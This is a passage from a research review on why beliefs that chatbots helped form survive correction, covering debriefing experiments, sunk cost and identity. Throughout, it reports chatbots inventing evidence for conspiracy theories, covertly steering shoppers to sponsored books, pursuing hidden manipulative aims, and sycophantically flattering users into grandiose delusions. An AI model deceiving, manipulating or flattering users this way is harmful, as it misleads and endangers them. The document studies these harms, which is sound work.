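- second experiment: −3.2 ÷ 11.9 = −0.27

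A negative retained effect means that the correction removed more belief than the AI had added. One participant in the second experiment was 49% sure that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o argued for this claim, the participant was 99% sure. The second chatbot explained, among other things, that the trails are usually contrails, which form when water vapour from the engines condenses. The participant's final rating was 10%, a retained effect of −0.78.

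Belief probably fell below its starting point because the correction also argued against the theory, which would have lowered belief even in people whom nobody had misled. A comparison within the experiments suggests that the false case still had some influence after the correction. People who heard only the case against the theory ended 12.1 points below their starting point in the first experiment and 12.9 points below in the second. People who were misled and then corrected ended only 5.8 and 3.2 points below theirs. The comparison is rough because the two conversations against the theory had different instructions, but it shows why a retained effect below zero does not prove that the original persuasion has stopped influencing belief.

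In the fourth experiment, three newer models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4) raised belief by 16 to 23 points, and the same corrective conversation with the older GPT-4o again reversed the effect. This time Costello and colleagues also gave the corrective conversation to the group whose chatbot, also allowed to invent evidence, had argued against the theory. Belief in that group stayed low. If corrections worked only by discrediting the first chatbot, exposing its false claims should have pushed belief back up there. The facts in the second conversation therefore seem to have mattered more than the discovery that the first chatbot was unreliable.

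These results are weak evidence about entrenched beliefs. The participants began uncertain, talked to the chatbot once and received the correction within minutes. They rated their belief immediately afterwards, and the paper reports no later rating, so the correction's effect may also have faded. Their consent form had also included a warning that some of the information might be inaccurate. The corrective chatbot could read every message in the conversation and the first chatbot's secret instructions, an advantage a relative seldom has.

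A correction that rebuts false claims one by one also has fewer to rebut, and may have none, when the AI has misled someone by selecting true claims. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the conspiracy theory still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second. Correcting a belief of this kind requires supplying the facts that the AI left out.

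### When people learn about the bias and keep the opinion

In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Science Advances, March 2026), Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found no benefit from disclosure. In two experiments, 2,582 people wrote short essays on public issues, many of them with an AI that suggested one-sided ways to continue their sentences. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that, in the first experiment, people whose assistant favoured standardized testing in schools ended up nearly half a point closer to that view, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. The shift also occurred among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. Reading the AI's arguments as a plain list had a weaker effect.

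The second experiment, with 1,097 people, tested telling participants that the assistant was biased, either before the task or immediately after it. The researchers had recorded participants' opinions weeks earlier on the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. Neither message reduced the shift in opinion, so the debriefing had a retained effect of about 1, meaning that roughly all of the shift remained.

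Most participants thought the assistant was reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them. This may explain why the debriefing failed. People can accept that a tool is biased and still keep an opinion because they believe they reached it themselves. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, called this kind of influence "the subtlest of manipulations" in the Science News article *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In the odds example, the user went back to 10% as soon as he accepted that the chatbot's agreement was worthless. The essay writers learned something similar about their assistant, but they would have had to recognize its influence before they could discount it.

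Writing the essay may also have made the opinion feel like the participants' own. Dolan reports that Williams-Ceci considers three explanations possible. People may have adjusted their attitudes to match what they had written, inferred their attitudes from it, or found that arguments for the AI's side came to mind more easily. The experiments cannot show which is right. The subject matter could also explain part of the difference from the conspiracy experiments, because an opinion about the death penalty can rest on values that no fact-check would change.

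The evidence from shopping is easier to misread. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 regular readers choose an e-book from a large catalogue. The researchers had secretly picked a random fifth of the books to be "sponsored". Participants could then keep their chosen book or take one dollar instead, and 30% to 39% kept the book. After learning the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, participants chose again between the book and the dollar.

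| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Change in share keeping their book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | −1.2 points (not significant) |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first and described them neutrally | 26.8% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | about −5 points |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | −5.0 points |
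| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide its intent | 40.7% | about −5 points |

In the three groups whose chatbot promoted sponsored books, roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book gave it up after the debriefing. The change was small, but most people had no strong reason to reverse their choice. The sponsored books were selected at random, so learning that a book was sponsored gave participants no information about its quality, and many had chosen an unsponsored book. The result shows that people seldom give up a purchase after learning that a chatbot steered them towards it, but it does not show that they held on to a false belief.

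The warning and labels reduced the share of participants choosing a sponsored book by only 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. When Salvi and colleagues asked these participants which books the chatbot had favoured, they averaged only 35% accuracy, even though the labels had been on screen throughout. Some of them apparently never connected the label with the chatbot's advice.

### Warnings before and during the conversation

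Warnings appear to work better when people can check the AI's advice for themselves. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), volunteers acted as doctors and classified images of tissue as healthy or diseased, depending on whether they contained more dark or light cells. A simulated AI recommended an answer for each image, but was always wrong about images with one particular mix of cells. After 60 images, the researchers switched the AI off and participants classified another 25 on their own. The errors they made without the AI on images with that mix show whether they had picked up its mistake.

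In the first experiment, with 175 students, some participants read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. While the AI was on, they misclassified 13% of the critical images, compared with 29% among people told nothing about its accuracy. People told that the AI was 80% correct misclassified 20%. The "20% wrong" message clearly helped only in the second half of the AI phase, and the groups did not differ reliably once the AI was off. In the second experiment, a general statement that AI can be biased and make mistakes reduced errors across both phases.

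The third experiment, with 243 people, found much less protection. While the AI was advising them, participants who had read the general warning got 32% of the critical images wrong, compared with 35% for those who had not and 4% for people who worked without AI. After the AI was turned off, the error rates were 15%, 24% and 6% respectively. Only the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never used the AI. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning helped, but the evidence is weak because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other.

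All these warnings came before the AI gave advice, so they prevented errors rather than correcting beliefs people already held. The task was also very easy, and participants who doubted the AI could look again at the cells on the screen. People writing about fracking had no comparable way to check.

More specific warnings during a conversation have produced a much larger benefit. In Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a hidden, harmful aim, such as steering someone who asked about money towards risky decisions. After the chatbot's third reply, about half of them saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, an interface named DISARM put a tag under each manipulative reply. Users could open the reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, the name of the tactic, an explanation of how it might be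 influencing them and the hidden motive behind it.

People without DISARM moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim on a 100-point scale, and people with it moved 3.3 points. Both groups became about 11 points more confident in their answers, so the disclosures changed people's conclusions without making them less confident. Users challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than one in twenty messages, and about 40% of their messages just continued the conversation.

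DISARM showed people which sentence was meant to influence them and how, which the debriefing in the writing experiment apparently did not. Timing may matter as well, and Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings have to appear alongside the biased text to work. But DISARM took its labels from a plan the chatbot had to make before each reply, and no such plan is available outside a laboratory. When Smith and colleagues asked another AI model to detect the tactics from the text alone, its labels hardly matched those of the human raters, who agreed only moderately with each other. The participants had also chosen from topics on which they had low belief and low confidence. They learned about the chatbot's aim at the end but did not rate their belief again, so nobody knows whether a debriefing would have reversed the 15-point shift.

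### Why beliefs survive the loss of their evidence

People can keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was false, which psychologists call belief perseverance. In 1975 Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked people to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and gave them scores fixed in advance, regardless of how well they did. The experimenters then told them how the scores had been set. People who had received high scores still rated their ability at the task higher than people who had received low scores did.

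The usual explanation is that people quickly find reasons for what they have learned. Someone with a high score might remember being a good judge of character, and that memory remains after the score turns out to be fake. Ross and his colleagues also tried a fuller debriefing, which told participants that the score was false and explained belief perseverance and how it might be affecting them. This generally removed the false self-assessments.

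Factual beliefs show a similar pattern, the continued influence effect, in which people keep using information after accepting that it is false. In an experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert (1994), people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still blamed the paint or gas when they answered questions about the fire. They did so less often if the correction also supplied another cause, such as arson.

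A replacement explanation helps because a bare retraction leaves a gap in the story. *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* (Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues, 2026) describes this as one of the earliest explanations of continued influence. In the paper's experiments, a total of 1,372 people read that a fall in gun ownership had brought violent crime in Kentucky to its lowest level in 50 years. A correction, which the researchers attributed to an AI fact-checker, stated that gun ownership had not changed but gave no other reason for the fall in crime. People continued to believe the claim more when it suited their existing views on gun control, though less so if they had read that the fact-checker was 97% accurate rather than 67%.

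Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, show that corrections reduce belief in misinformation, but their estimates of how much influence the misinformation keeps differ widely. One cited by Amaddio and colleagues found that corrections had a moderate average effect on belief, a correlation of 0.35, with weaker results for politics and marketing. Chan and colleagues (2017) estimated that the influence remaining after correction was large, between 0.75 and 1.06 standard deviations, while Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) found that it was close to zero, a correlation of −0.05, though still statistically significant. The size probably depends heavily on the kind of misinformation and how researchers measure its influence.

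These two analyses also identify conditions that make correction harder. Chan and colleagues found that misinformation persisted more when people had produced their own reasons for believing it. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections were less effective when the misinformation came from a credible source, when people had encountered it several times and when the correction came late. All four conditions are common in a delusional spiral. Brooks spent three weeks working out reasons for his theory with a chatbot he had always found to be right. None of the AI experiments that measured the effect of a correction combined all four conditions.

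Chan and colleagues also found that detailed corrections reduced belief more than brief ones but, to their surprise, were also associated with greater persistence of the misinformation. The first finding fits the contrast between the conspiracy and writing experiments, but those experiments also differed in subject, task and measurement. Costello and colleagues measured belief only after participants had received both the notice and the rebuttal, so they could not separate the effects of the two. A direct test would use the same AI to mislead all participants, then give some only a notice and others the notice plus a rebuttal with a replacement explanation.

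### Beliefs people already held

AI dialogues can also correct beliefs that people held before the experiment. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand introduced the method in 2024 in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. More than 2,000 people described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, and a chatbot answered their reasons over three rounds. According to the summary in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (Corbett and Tangen, 2025), belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

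Facts appear to be essential. Corbett and Tangen describe a later experiment by Costello and colleagues in which the effect disappeared when the chatbot tried to persuade people without evidence, but remained when it supplied the facts with no instruction to persuade. In other experiments, the method also worked when people thought they were talking to a human expert. These results suggest that a well-informed relative or clinician could use the same approach, although few people can answer an unfamiliar argument as quickly as a chatbot.

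Corbett and Tangen applied the method to popular myths about psychology, such as that people use only 10% of their brains. They tested the myth that each of their 375 participants believed most strongly. One group discussed their myth with a chatbot that argued against it, another read a textbook passage of similar length, and a third chatted with an AI about an unrelated topic, such as whether dogs or cats are better. The table shows average belief, from 0 to 100, among people who completed every survey.

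| Group | Before | Just after | 10 days later | 2 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue about the myth | 91 | 52 | 50 | 57 |
| Textbook passage | 93 | 62 | 64 | 66 |
| Unrelated AI chat | 89 | 85 | 78 | 75 |

Compared with a group that nobody had corrected, the AI dialogue lowered belief by 35 points at first and 20 points after two months, so about two fifths of the effect had gone. Within the dialogue group, belief was 39 points lower just after the conversation and still 34 points lower two months later. But by then belief had also fallen by 14 points in the uncorrected group, probably because the researchers had picked each person's highest rating, and unusually high ratings tend to be lower the next time people answer. The textbook passage's effect, calculated the same way, fell from 27 points to about 13. After two months, the difference between the AI dialogue and the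 textbook was no longer statistically significant.

The averages also combine very different responses. Before the AI dialogue, nearly everyone in the group was close to 91, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Afterwards the standard deviation was 31, as some people gave up the myth almost entirely while others barely moved. A single good correction therefore left some people largely unconvinced, even though they had no obvious stake in the belief. Correcting one myth also did not reduce belief in the others.

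A new belief can still be hard to correct. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested the method within days of two shootings: the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Among people who already suspected a conspiracy, a conversation of about seven minutes reduced belief by 7.0 points after the first shooting and 7.5 after the second, compared with a conversation about an unrelated topic. A list of 15 facts with sources reduced it by only about one point. The researchers suggest that the beliefs had not yet "hardened", but the effect was still modest.

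The Trump experiment also suggests that a correction can work without a replacement explanation. Almost nothing was known about the gunman's motive, so the chatbot could not fully explain the attack. It relied less on facts than it did in conversations about older conspiracy theories, and more often urged caution, asked questions and pointed people to credible sources. The effect was nearly as large as in the Kirk experiment, where more information was available. A replacement explanation may make a correction stronger, but people can also become less convinced when they see how little anyone knows.

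The follow-up surveys covered different events from the ones first discussed, so the experiments cannot show how much of the correction faded. After a second attempt on Trump's life two months later, people who had been through the first corrective conversation had about half the odds of believing that the truth would stay hidden. The Kirk follow-up, about a month after the first survey, showed no such benefit for beliefs about a shooting at a church in Michigan. At the individual level, about 12% of each person's earlier change in belief still showed in their views of the church shooting, but this correlation does not establish that the correction caused those views.

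How well a correction works also depends on whether people trust its source. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as a belief in the benefits of rent control. Among people who received no warning about ChatGPT, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less, among those who had first read a strongly worded warning that ChatGPT was biased against their political party. Of the people who had held the misconception firmly, 34% reversed their view without a warning, compared with 22% after the strong warning.

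The people who read this warning wrote more and argued more, but the correction still had most of its effect. The warning about bias worked here, unlike in the writing experiment, perhaps because it gave people a reason to resist a view they already disagreed with. The essay writers would have had to give up an opinion they now regarded as their own. A family that warns someone against every chatbot may therefore do little to weaken the belief the first one helped to form, and may make the person less willing to accept a correction from another, such as the one Brooks eventually got from Gemini.

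## Sunk cost: money, time and public commitments

The volunteers in these correction experiments lost nothing by changing their minds. But James, a man from upstate New York who came to believe that ChatGPT was alive, told NPR that he had secretly spent $900 on a computer setup to free it from OpenAI. Giving up the belief meant admitting that he had wasted the money.

A sunk cost is money, time or reputation that a person has already spent and cannot recover. It should not affect what they do next, because it is gone whatever they decide. In practice, it may keep them believing something false. If they spent it because of the belief, admitting the mistake means accepting that it was wasted. Continuing to believe postpones that admission but often leads to more spending, much as a victim of romance fraud may send another payment to try to recover the earlier ones. Nobody has measured this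 process in beliefs formed with an AI. The evidence comes from case reports and older experiments, most of which asked people about imaginary business decisions.

### What people in spirals spent

Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, interviewed nine people who said they had been through a spiral. Some had publicized work they did with a chatbot, contacted outsiders or pursued patents. Interviewees also described lost sleep, lost money and strained relationships. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* describes two cases in more detail. Chad Nicholls, who has a background in coding, spent six months trying to build a therapeutic chatbot. Micky Small, a writer, went to meet a soulmate whom ChatGPT had invented.

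| Person | What the belief cost | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Allan Brooks | About 300 hours, and warnings to officials in two countries | Silence from the people he contacted, then Gemini's answer |
| James | $900 and a secret project | A newspaper article about Brooks |
| Chad Nicholls | Six months of work, money and time with his family | A television report about Brooks |
| Micky Small | Two trips to meet someone who did not exist | The second failed meeting |

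A man called Dex told NPR that his marriage ended after his wife said she had begun communicating with spirits through ChatGPT. He joined a support group hoping to reconnect with her, but has given up that hope.

Only some of what these people gave up was an investment they could expect to recover if the belief was true. Nicholls's product and James's computer would have been worth the money if the chatbot had been right, but Nicholls would not have got his sleep back either way. The four people in the table also all stopped believing and then talked to reporters, so their stories can't show how many others keep believing because of what they have spent.

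### Waste, blame and inconsistency

Psychologists have three main explanations for why people persist after a costly mistake. One is that people hate waste. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) randomly charged the first 60 buyers of season tickets at a university theatre $15 (the full price), $13 or $8. They excluded six people who bought as couples, leaving 54. Over the first five plays, those who had paid $15 used an average of 4.11 tickets, compared with 3.32 for those who had paid $13 and 3.29 for those who had paid $8. Over the last five plays, there was no reliable difference. The finding is fragile because the sample was small and the result passes the usual statistical threshold only on a one-sided test.

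Another of their experiments is closer to the question of belief. Students imagined running an airline company that was developing a plane invisible to radar when a rival began selling a better one. If the project was already 90% complete, 41 of 48 students said they would spend the last million dollars of the budget to finish it. If the project had not begun, only 10 of 60 said they would spend a million dollars on it. Other students rated the plane's chance of financial success from 0 to 100. Their average rating was 41 if the company had already spent most of the money and 34 if it had spent nothing.

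Past spending may therefore raise conviction as well as willingness to continue, though 7 points is a small difference. That difference may also have another cause, because the first plane was a $10 million design and the second a $1 million design. Arkes and Blumer showed that the dollar amounts did not explain the students' decisions to spend, but they did not run the same check on the ratings.

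The second explanation is that people persist to justify themselves, which researchers call escalation of commitment. In a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw, business students played the financial head of a company and gave $10 million to one of its two product lines. They then learned that their choice had done badly over the next five years, and divided another $20 million between the two lines. On average, they gave about $13 million to the failing line. Students who read that someone else had made the first choice gave it about $9 million. The company had wasted the same amount in both cases, so a dislike of waste cannot explain the difference.

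Responsibility for a decision can also change how people interpret new evidence. In experiments by Schultze et al. (2012), people who had made the first decision evaluated later information in a way that favoured reinvesting. This bias partly explained their escalation. People would show the same bias when evaluating a correction if they treat a belief they have invested in as they treat a failing project.

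Staw's result has not replicated well. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated the experiment with 365 people, about 50% more than in the original, and found no escalation. Participants put more money into the more promising product line. A later attempt, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support. Białek and colleagues had left out one step, in which Staw asked the students who made the first choice to justify it briefly in writing. Defending a decision may commit people more than making it does, but neither experiment was designed to test this.

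The third explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs and actions conflict. Leon Festinger, who set out the theory in 1957, argued that people often reduce this discomfort by changing the belief. Someone reducing dissonance would come to believe more in a project they carry on with, whereas someone who carries on because they hate waste may privately expect it to fail.

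The best way to help depends on which explanation is right. If people hate waste, finding some use for what they have already spent should help. If they are defending their judgement, removing the blame or letting someone else decide should help. If dissonance theory is right, a helper could offer them an outside reason for what they did, such as the chatbot's design encouraging it, so that they no longer need the belief to make sense of their behaviour.

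The evidence is strongest for the basic effect of money already spent. *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) combined 98 estimates from research published between 1976 and 2013 and found clear evidence that people favour the option they have already paid for, though the size of the effect depended on the kind of decision. The effect weakened with time when people were deciding whether to use something they had bought, as with the theatre tickets. A spiral is more like an unfinished project that the person puts more into every day.

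That analysis covered only money, but many people in spirals mainly spend time. One idea is that time already spent influences people more if they account for it as they would for money. Petrov et al. tested this and found no support for it.

### The prophecy that failed

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, is the most famous evidence that costly beliefs survive failure. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The psychologists and their paid observers joined the group, posing as believers. When nothing happened, Martin announced that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. According to the book, committed members kept their faith and began seeking publicity, which they had previously avoided.

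*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) used Festinger's newly unsealed papers to argue that this account is largely false. The group had been recruiting for months before the flood was due. The researchers had also influenced its members, who treated Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry.

On the night the prophecy failed, Riecken mocked Martin's first attempt to explain it and walked out. Charles Laughead, a physician who had lost his university job for promoting the prophecy, followed him. Riecken said he was struggling with his faith and asked for help. Laughead replied that he had given up nearly everything and cut every tie. "I can't afford to doubt," he said. Martin wrote the message about the cancelled flood only after Riecken went back inside and declared that his doubts were gone.

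Laughead described the sunk cost mechanism almost exactly, but he was answering a plea from a man he revered. His losses also did not sustain the prophecy for long. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she had never really expected a saucer to pick her up physically, and Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted. The group dissolved, and the 24 volumes of Martin's later teachings do not defend the prediction.

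Kelly counts this as abandoning the belief. Those two remarks could also be ways of dropping a prediction without admitting a mistake, and both Martin and Laughead kept believing in messages from aliens. Kelly objects that such beliefs were common in UFO circles and did not depend on Martin. This is a fair criticism of the book, but it would be little comfort to a family, because a relative in a spiral might likewise give up one failed prediction and keep trusting the chatbot that made it.

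Studies of other groups support the book only in part. Kelly cites a 1962 study of a Pentecostal group whose members largely kept their faith when the disaster they had predicted did not come, but did not try to win converts. He also cites a 1983 study of a Baha'i group that lost members and enthusiasm. He adds that researchers can more easily find groups that survive a failed prophecy than groups that collapse, which makes survival look more common than it is.

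Dissonance theory does not depend on this one story, but its best-known laboratory method has problems too. In that method, people write an essay against their own opinion, and the theory predicts that their opinion will move further towards the essay if they felt free to refuse. Vaidis et al. (2024) repeated the experiment across many laboratories in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* and found that feeling free to refuse made no significant difference. A planned re-analysis, *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance*, draws on 3,822 participants in 18 countries. In *When Replication Fails*, a reply to critics, Sleegers et al. (2024) say that many studies in this field were too small and that the method's reliability is in serious doubt.

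One result held up, which is that people who wrote against their own opinion changed it more than people who wrote a neutral essay. This resembles the experiment in which biased writing assistants shifted people's attitudes, and it matters for spirals because users write so much in support of their beliefs. Reducing people's sense of choice did not reduce the change in their opinions, which weakens the case for offering an outside excuse. There is also no good evidence that people usually believe more strongly after a failure in which they lose a lot.

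### Public and private commitments

James's friends knew he was excited about an AI project, but not how far it had gone. When he realized what had happened and sent them the article about Brooks, they answered with sympathy. He had lost $900 but had no public claim to take back. Brooks had warned of a danger under his own name, so giving up the belief also meant accepting that he had raised a false alarm.

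Other people may reward someone for sticking to a public commitment. Umphres (2020) reports four experiments and a replication with 2,754 American adults, who rated people deciding whether to continue with something. They rated those who continued after an earlier investment as more competent, warm and confident than those who stopped. When there was no earlier investment, they gave higher ratings to those who stopped. A person who persists in public may therefore be protecting a real social advantage, whether or not they feel ashamed of having been wrong.

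But a public commitment can also test a belief. Brooks began to doubt his when nobody answered his warnings, whereas James's secrecy protected his project from that kind of disappointment. A relative who stops someone from contacting experts to prevent embarrassment may also remove a source of doubt. The risk of going public is that an expert or a friend replies with encouragement.

### Ways to make stopping easier

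Researchers have measured several ways to reduce the influence of past spending, but none on beliefs formed with an AI. The most direct is to have someone else make the later decision. *Vicarious Entrapment* cites experiments in which people escalated their commitment less when they were not personally responsible for the original decision. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon studied a working organization and found conditional support for giving the later decision to a different person.

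A person can't hand a belief over to someone else, but they can let someone else decide about the next payment or check whether an invention works. Joe Alary did something like this when he hired programmers, who found that his files were meaningless. The person who decides or checks may need to have nothing invested in the project. *Vicarious Entrapment* is about how one person's investment can trap another, so a spouse whose savings went into the project may be a poor choice.

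Removing blame may help less than one would expect. Arkes and Blumer also asked students about the radar plane without making them president of the company. When the project was almost finished, 64% of these students thought the company should complete it, compared with 85% of those who had imagined being president. When nothing had been spent, the figures were 5% and 17%. Past spending therefore raised support by about 58 percentage points among students with no responsibility and about 69 among those in charge, so most of the effect remained even without a personal mistake to excuse. These were different groups of students answering a hypothetical question, but the result suggests that people who are reassured they aren't to blame will still be reluctant to waste what they have spent.

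Finding a use for past spending addresses that problem more directly. In another of Arkes and Blumer's scenarios, the owner of a printing company has recently spent $200,000 when a bankrupt competitor offers a superior press for $10,000. The offer was accepted by 49 of 64 students told that the money had gone on delivery trucks, but by only 43 of 81 told that it had gone on a press, apparently because the bargain made the earlier purchase look wasteful. Similarly, someone may accept help more readily if it lets them keep something from their effort, such as new programming skills. Brooks, James, Nicholls and Small now moderate the support group, where their experience is useful to other people. Nobody knows whether the prospect of such a role would help anyone to leave a spiral.

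Simply explaining the sunk cost fallacy to people seems to do little to prevent it. Arkes and Blumer asked students to choose between a $100 ski trip and a $50 trip that they expected to enjoy more, after paying for both. About a third chose the $100 trip whether or not they had studied economics, including in a group that had covered sunk costs in class that semester. Roth and colleagues also found no sign that economic training protects people from the fallacy.

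Indirect evidence supports stopping early. In a 1990 study that Roth and colleagues describe, people became steadily more willing to fund a project as the share of the budget already spent rose, so it may help to agree on exit points before most of the money is gone. Small, reversible steps might also help. Someone may find it easier to pause a patent application for a fortnight than to withdraw it, because they don't yet have to count the money as lost. But a pause leaves the belief in place, and the person may spend the fortnight discussing it with the chatbot.

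### When a loss brings doubt

A large loss can also make people reconsider. In one study that Białek and colleagues cite, the same participants showed the usual sunk cost effect when answering hypothetical questions and the reverse effect in an actual task. In a computer treasure hunt that Roth and colleagues describe, most players ignored what they had spent to reach an island when deciding whether to keep digging there. Much of the evidence comes from hypothetical scenarios, so it may exaggerate how strongly real losses keep people from quitting.

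After Small's soulmate failed to appear at a beach, she kept believing for about another month, then travelled an hour and a half to a bookshop to try again. When nobody came, she stopped believing. The second disappointment was a further loss to her, but it was also further evidence against what ChatGPT had told her.

The amount someone spends on a belief is not evidence of whether it is true. James could have spent $900 or $9,000 without learning anything about whether his chatbot was alive. Small's belief predicted something at a specific time and place, so it could visibly fail. Nicholls's project had no such deadline. His chatbot failed whenever he tested it, but ChatGPT told him each time that the work was real, and he continued for six months. A helper might therefore make more progress by asking what result the person expects, and by what date, than by adding up what they have already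 spent.

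## Identity: when the belief says who the person is

Micky Small made two wasted trips because of her belief, but it had also given her a new idea of who she was. ChatGPT told her that she was at least 12,000 years old, that she had been an Egyptian priestess and a French cabaret singer in earlier lives, and that she would win an Emmy. Small, who already believed in past lives, told CBS News that it was "everything I ever wanted", so she wanted to believe it. If the soulmate was an invention, the past lives ChatGPT described and the Emmy it predicted probably were too.

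Identity investment is how much giving up a belief would change a person's view of themselves. Nobody has measured it in people who have been through a delusional spiral, but interviews and chat logs suggest that it is common. Experiments on politics and conspiracy theories suggest that it hinders correction less than many people assume.

### How a belief becomes a role

Brooks objected early on that someone who had not finished high school could hardly be making mathematical discoveries. He told NPR that ChatGPT had replied that it was probably great that someone like him was making them, because he had a unique perspective. This reply turned his best reason for doubting the discovery into a reason to think he was the right person to make it. According to The Hustle, he had always sensed that he was built for more than corporate recruiting, so the role of discoverer also matched a wish he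 already had.

Other users came to their roles in different ways. Chad Nicholls asked for parenting advice, then talked about his own childhood trauma. ChatGPT told him that by sharing it he was teaching the chatbot empathy, and that he had found a new way to train AI. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, one user kept pasting in a message the chatbot had written to preserve its own personality. The chatbot claimed this had caused "emergent behavior" and credited the user with building a "symbolic consciousness scaffolding". Another user tried to found a church and wrote at length as a prophet.

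The role a belief gives someone usually comes with a task. James believed he had to rescue his chatbot, and Brooks believed he had to warn governments. *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, a 2026 poster by Yang and colleagues, quotes a person who felt the Tao was speaking to them directly and that they now had a job to do. Another person described the work with the chatbot as a "shortcut to being remembered, and to be seen, and to be discovered".

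Morrin and colleagues found grandiose beliefs in 58 of the 102 reports that described delusions, and persecutory beliefs in 35. They suggest that sycophancy might explain the difference, but the difference might also reflect who chose to send in a report.

A relative who tells such a person that the mathematics is wrong is also telling them that they are not a genius and that a chatbot fooled them. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether this makes people reject good evidence.

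### Protecting an identity or trusting the wrong source

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, holds that people often judge evidence by what accepting it would do to their standing in a group. In *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* (Kahan, 2016), he starts from the standard rule for revising a belief:

prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

The likelihood ratio is how much more likely the new evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false. A person who only wants the truth sets this ratio by the quality of the evidence, but in identity-protective reasoning, the person unconsciously sets it by whether the conclusion suits their group. Kahan argues that this can be rational, because one citizen's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate but can make that citizen lose friends.

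The rival view is that people reason sensibly but start from different beliefs and trust different sources. Suppose a man is 99% sure of his discovery, which is odds of 99 to 1, and his friend is undecided. Both read a criticism that ought to divide their odds by three. The friend drops from 50% to 25%, while the man drops from 99% to 97%. His family will think he ignored the criticism, although he gave it as much weight as his friend did. If he had given it no weight in order to protect his identity, he would have stayed at 99%, and nobody could reliably tell 99% from 97% by watching how he behaves.

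To tell the two apart, researchers have to change what a conclusion means for a person's identity while keeping everything else the same. Kahan describes an experiment in which people with opposing outlooks watched the same film of a protest. Some thought the protesters opposed abortion, and others thought they were campaigning for gay rights. People with the same outlook reported different facts depending on which cause they thought the protest was for. In another experiment, strong supporters of free markets rated the evidence for global warming much more highly after reading about geoengineering, a technological remedy that would not require limits on emissions.

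Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, object that the usual experiments on such reasoning change more than the motive. In one design, researchers describe identical methods as having reached either a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion. But a surprising conclusion is a legitimate reason to suspect the methods even when no identity is at stake, just as a reading of 40 degrees in a snowstorm is a reason to check the thermometer.

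Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, avoided this problem by changing only the order of the information. A rational person should reach the same conclusion whichever fact comes first. If party loyalty distorts how people read arguments, an endorsement from their own party should matter more when they see it before the arguments than after. In an experiment on real American ballot measures, the order made no difference. Party endorsements still had more than twice the influence of a reason in favour, but people seemed to use them as information from a source they trusted.

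A second experiment produced a different result. Little and Nunnari randomly assigned people to argue for or against a measure. Among people who learned their side only after reading the facts, intended "yes" votes were about 7% more common on the side arguing in favour than on the side arguing against. The gap was nearly 12% among people who knew their side before reading, because having a case to make changed how they took in the facts.

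Kahan's supporters also point out that the people who score highest on tests of reflective thinking are the most divided over climate change and gun control, as if they used their ability to defend their side. Kahan discusses this finding in the companion essay, *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2*. The evidence has weakened since Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) looked for a link between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large representative sample of Americans and found none.

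On the whole, the better-controlled experiments support the rival view when people are weighing information, and motivated reasoning when they are arguing a case. Someone in a spiral does a lot of both. Brooks trusted ChatGPT the way other people trust their political party, and he also spent days writing appeals to officials defending his theory.

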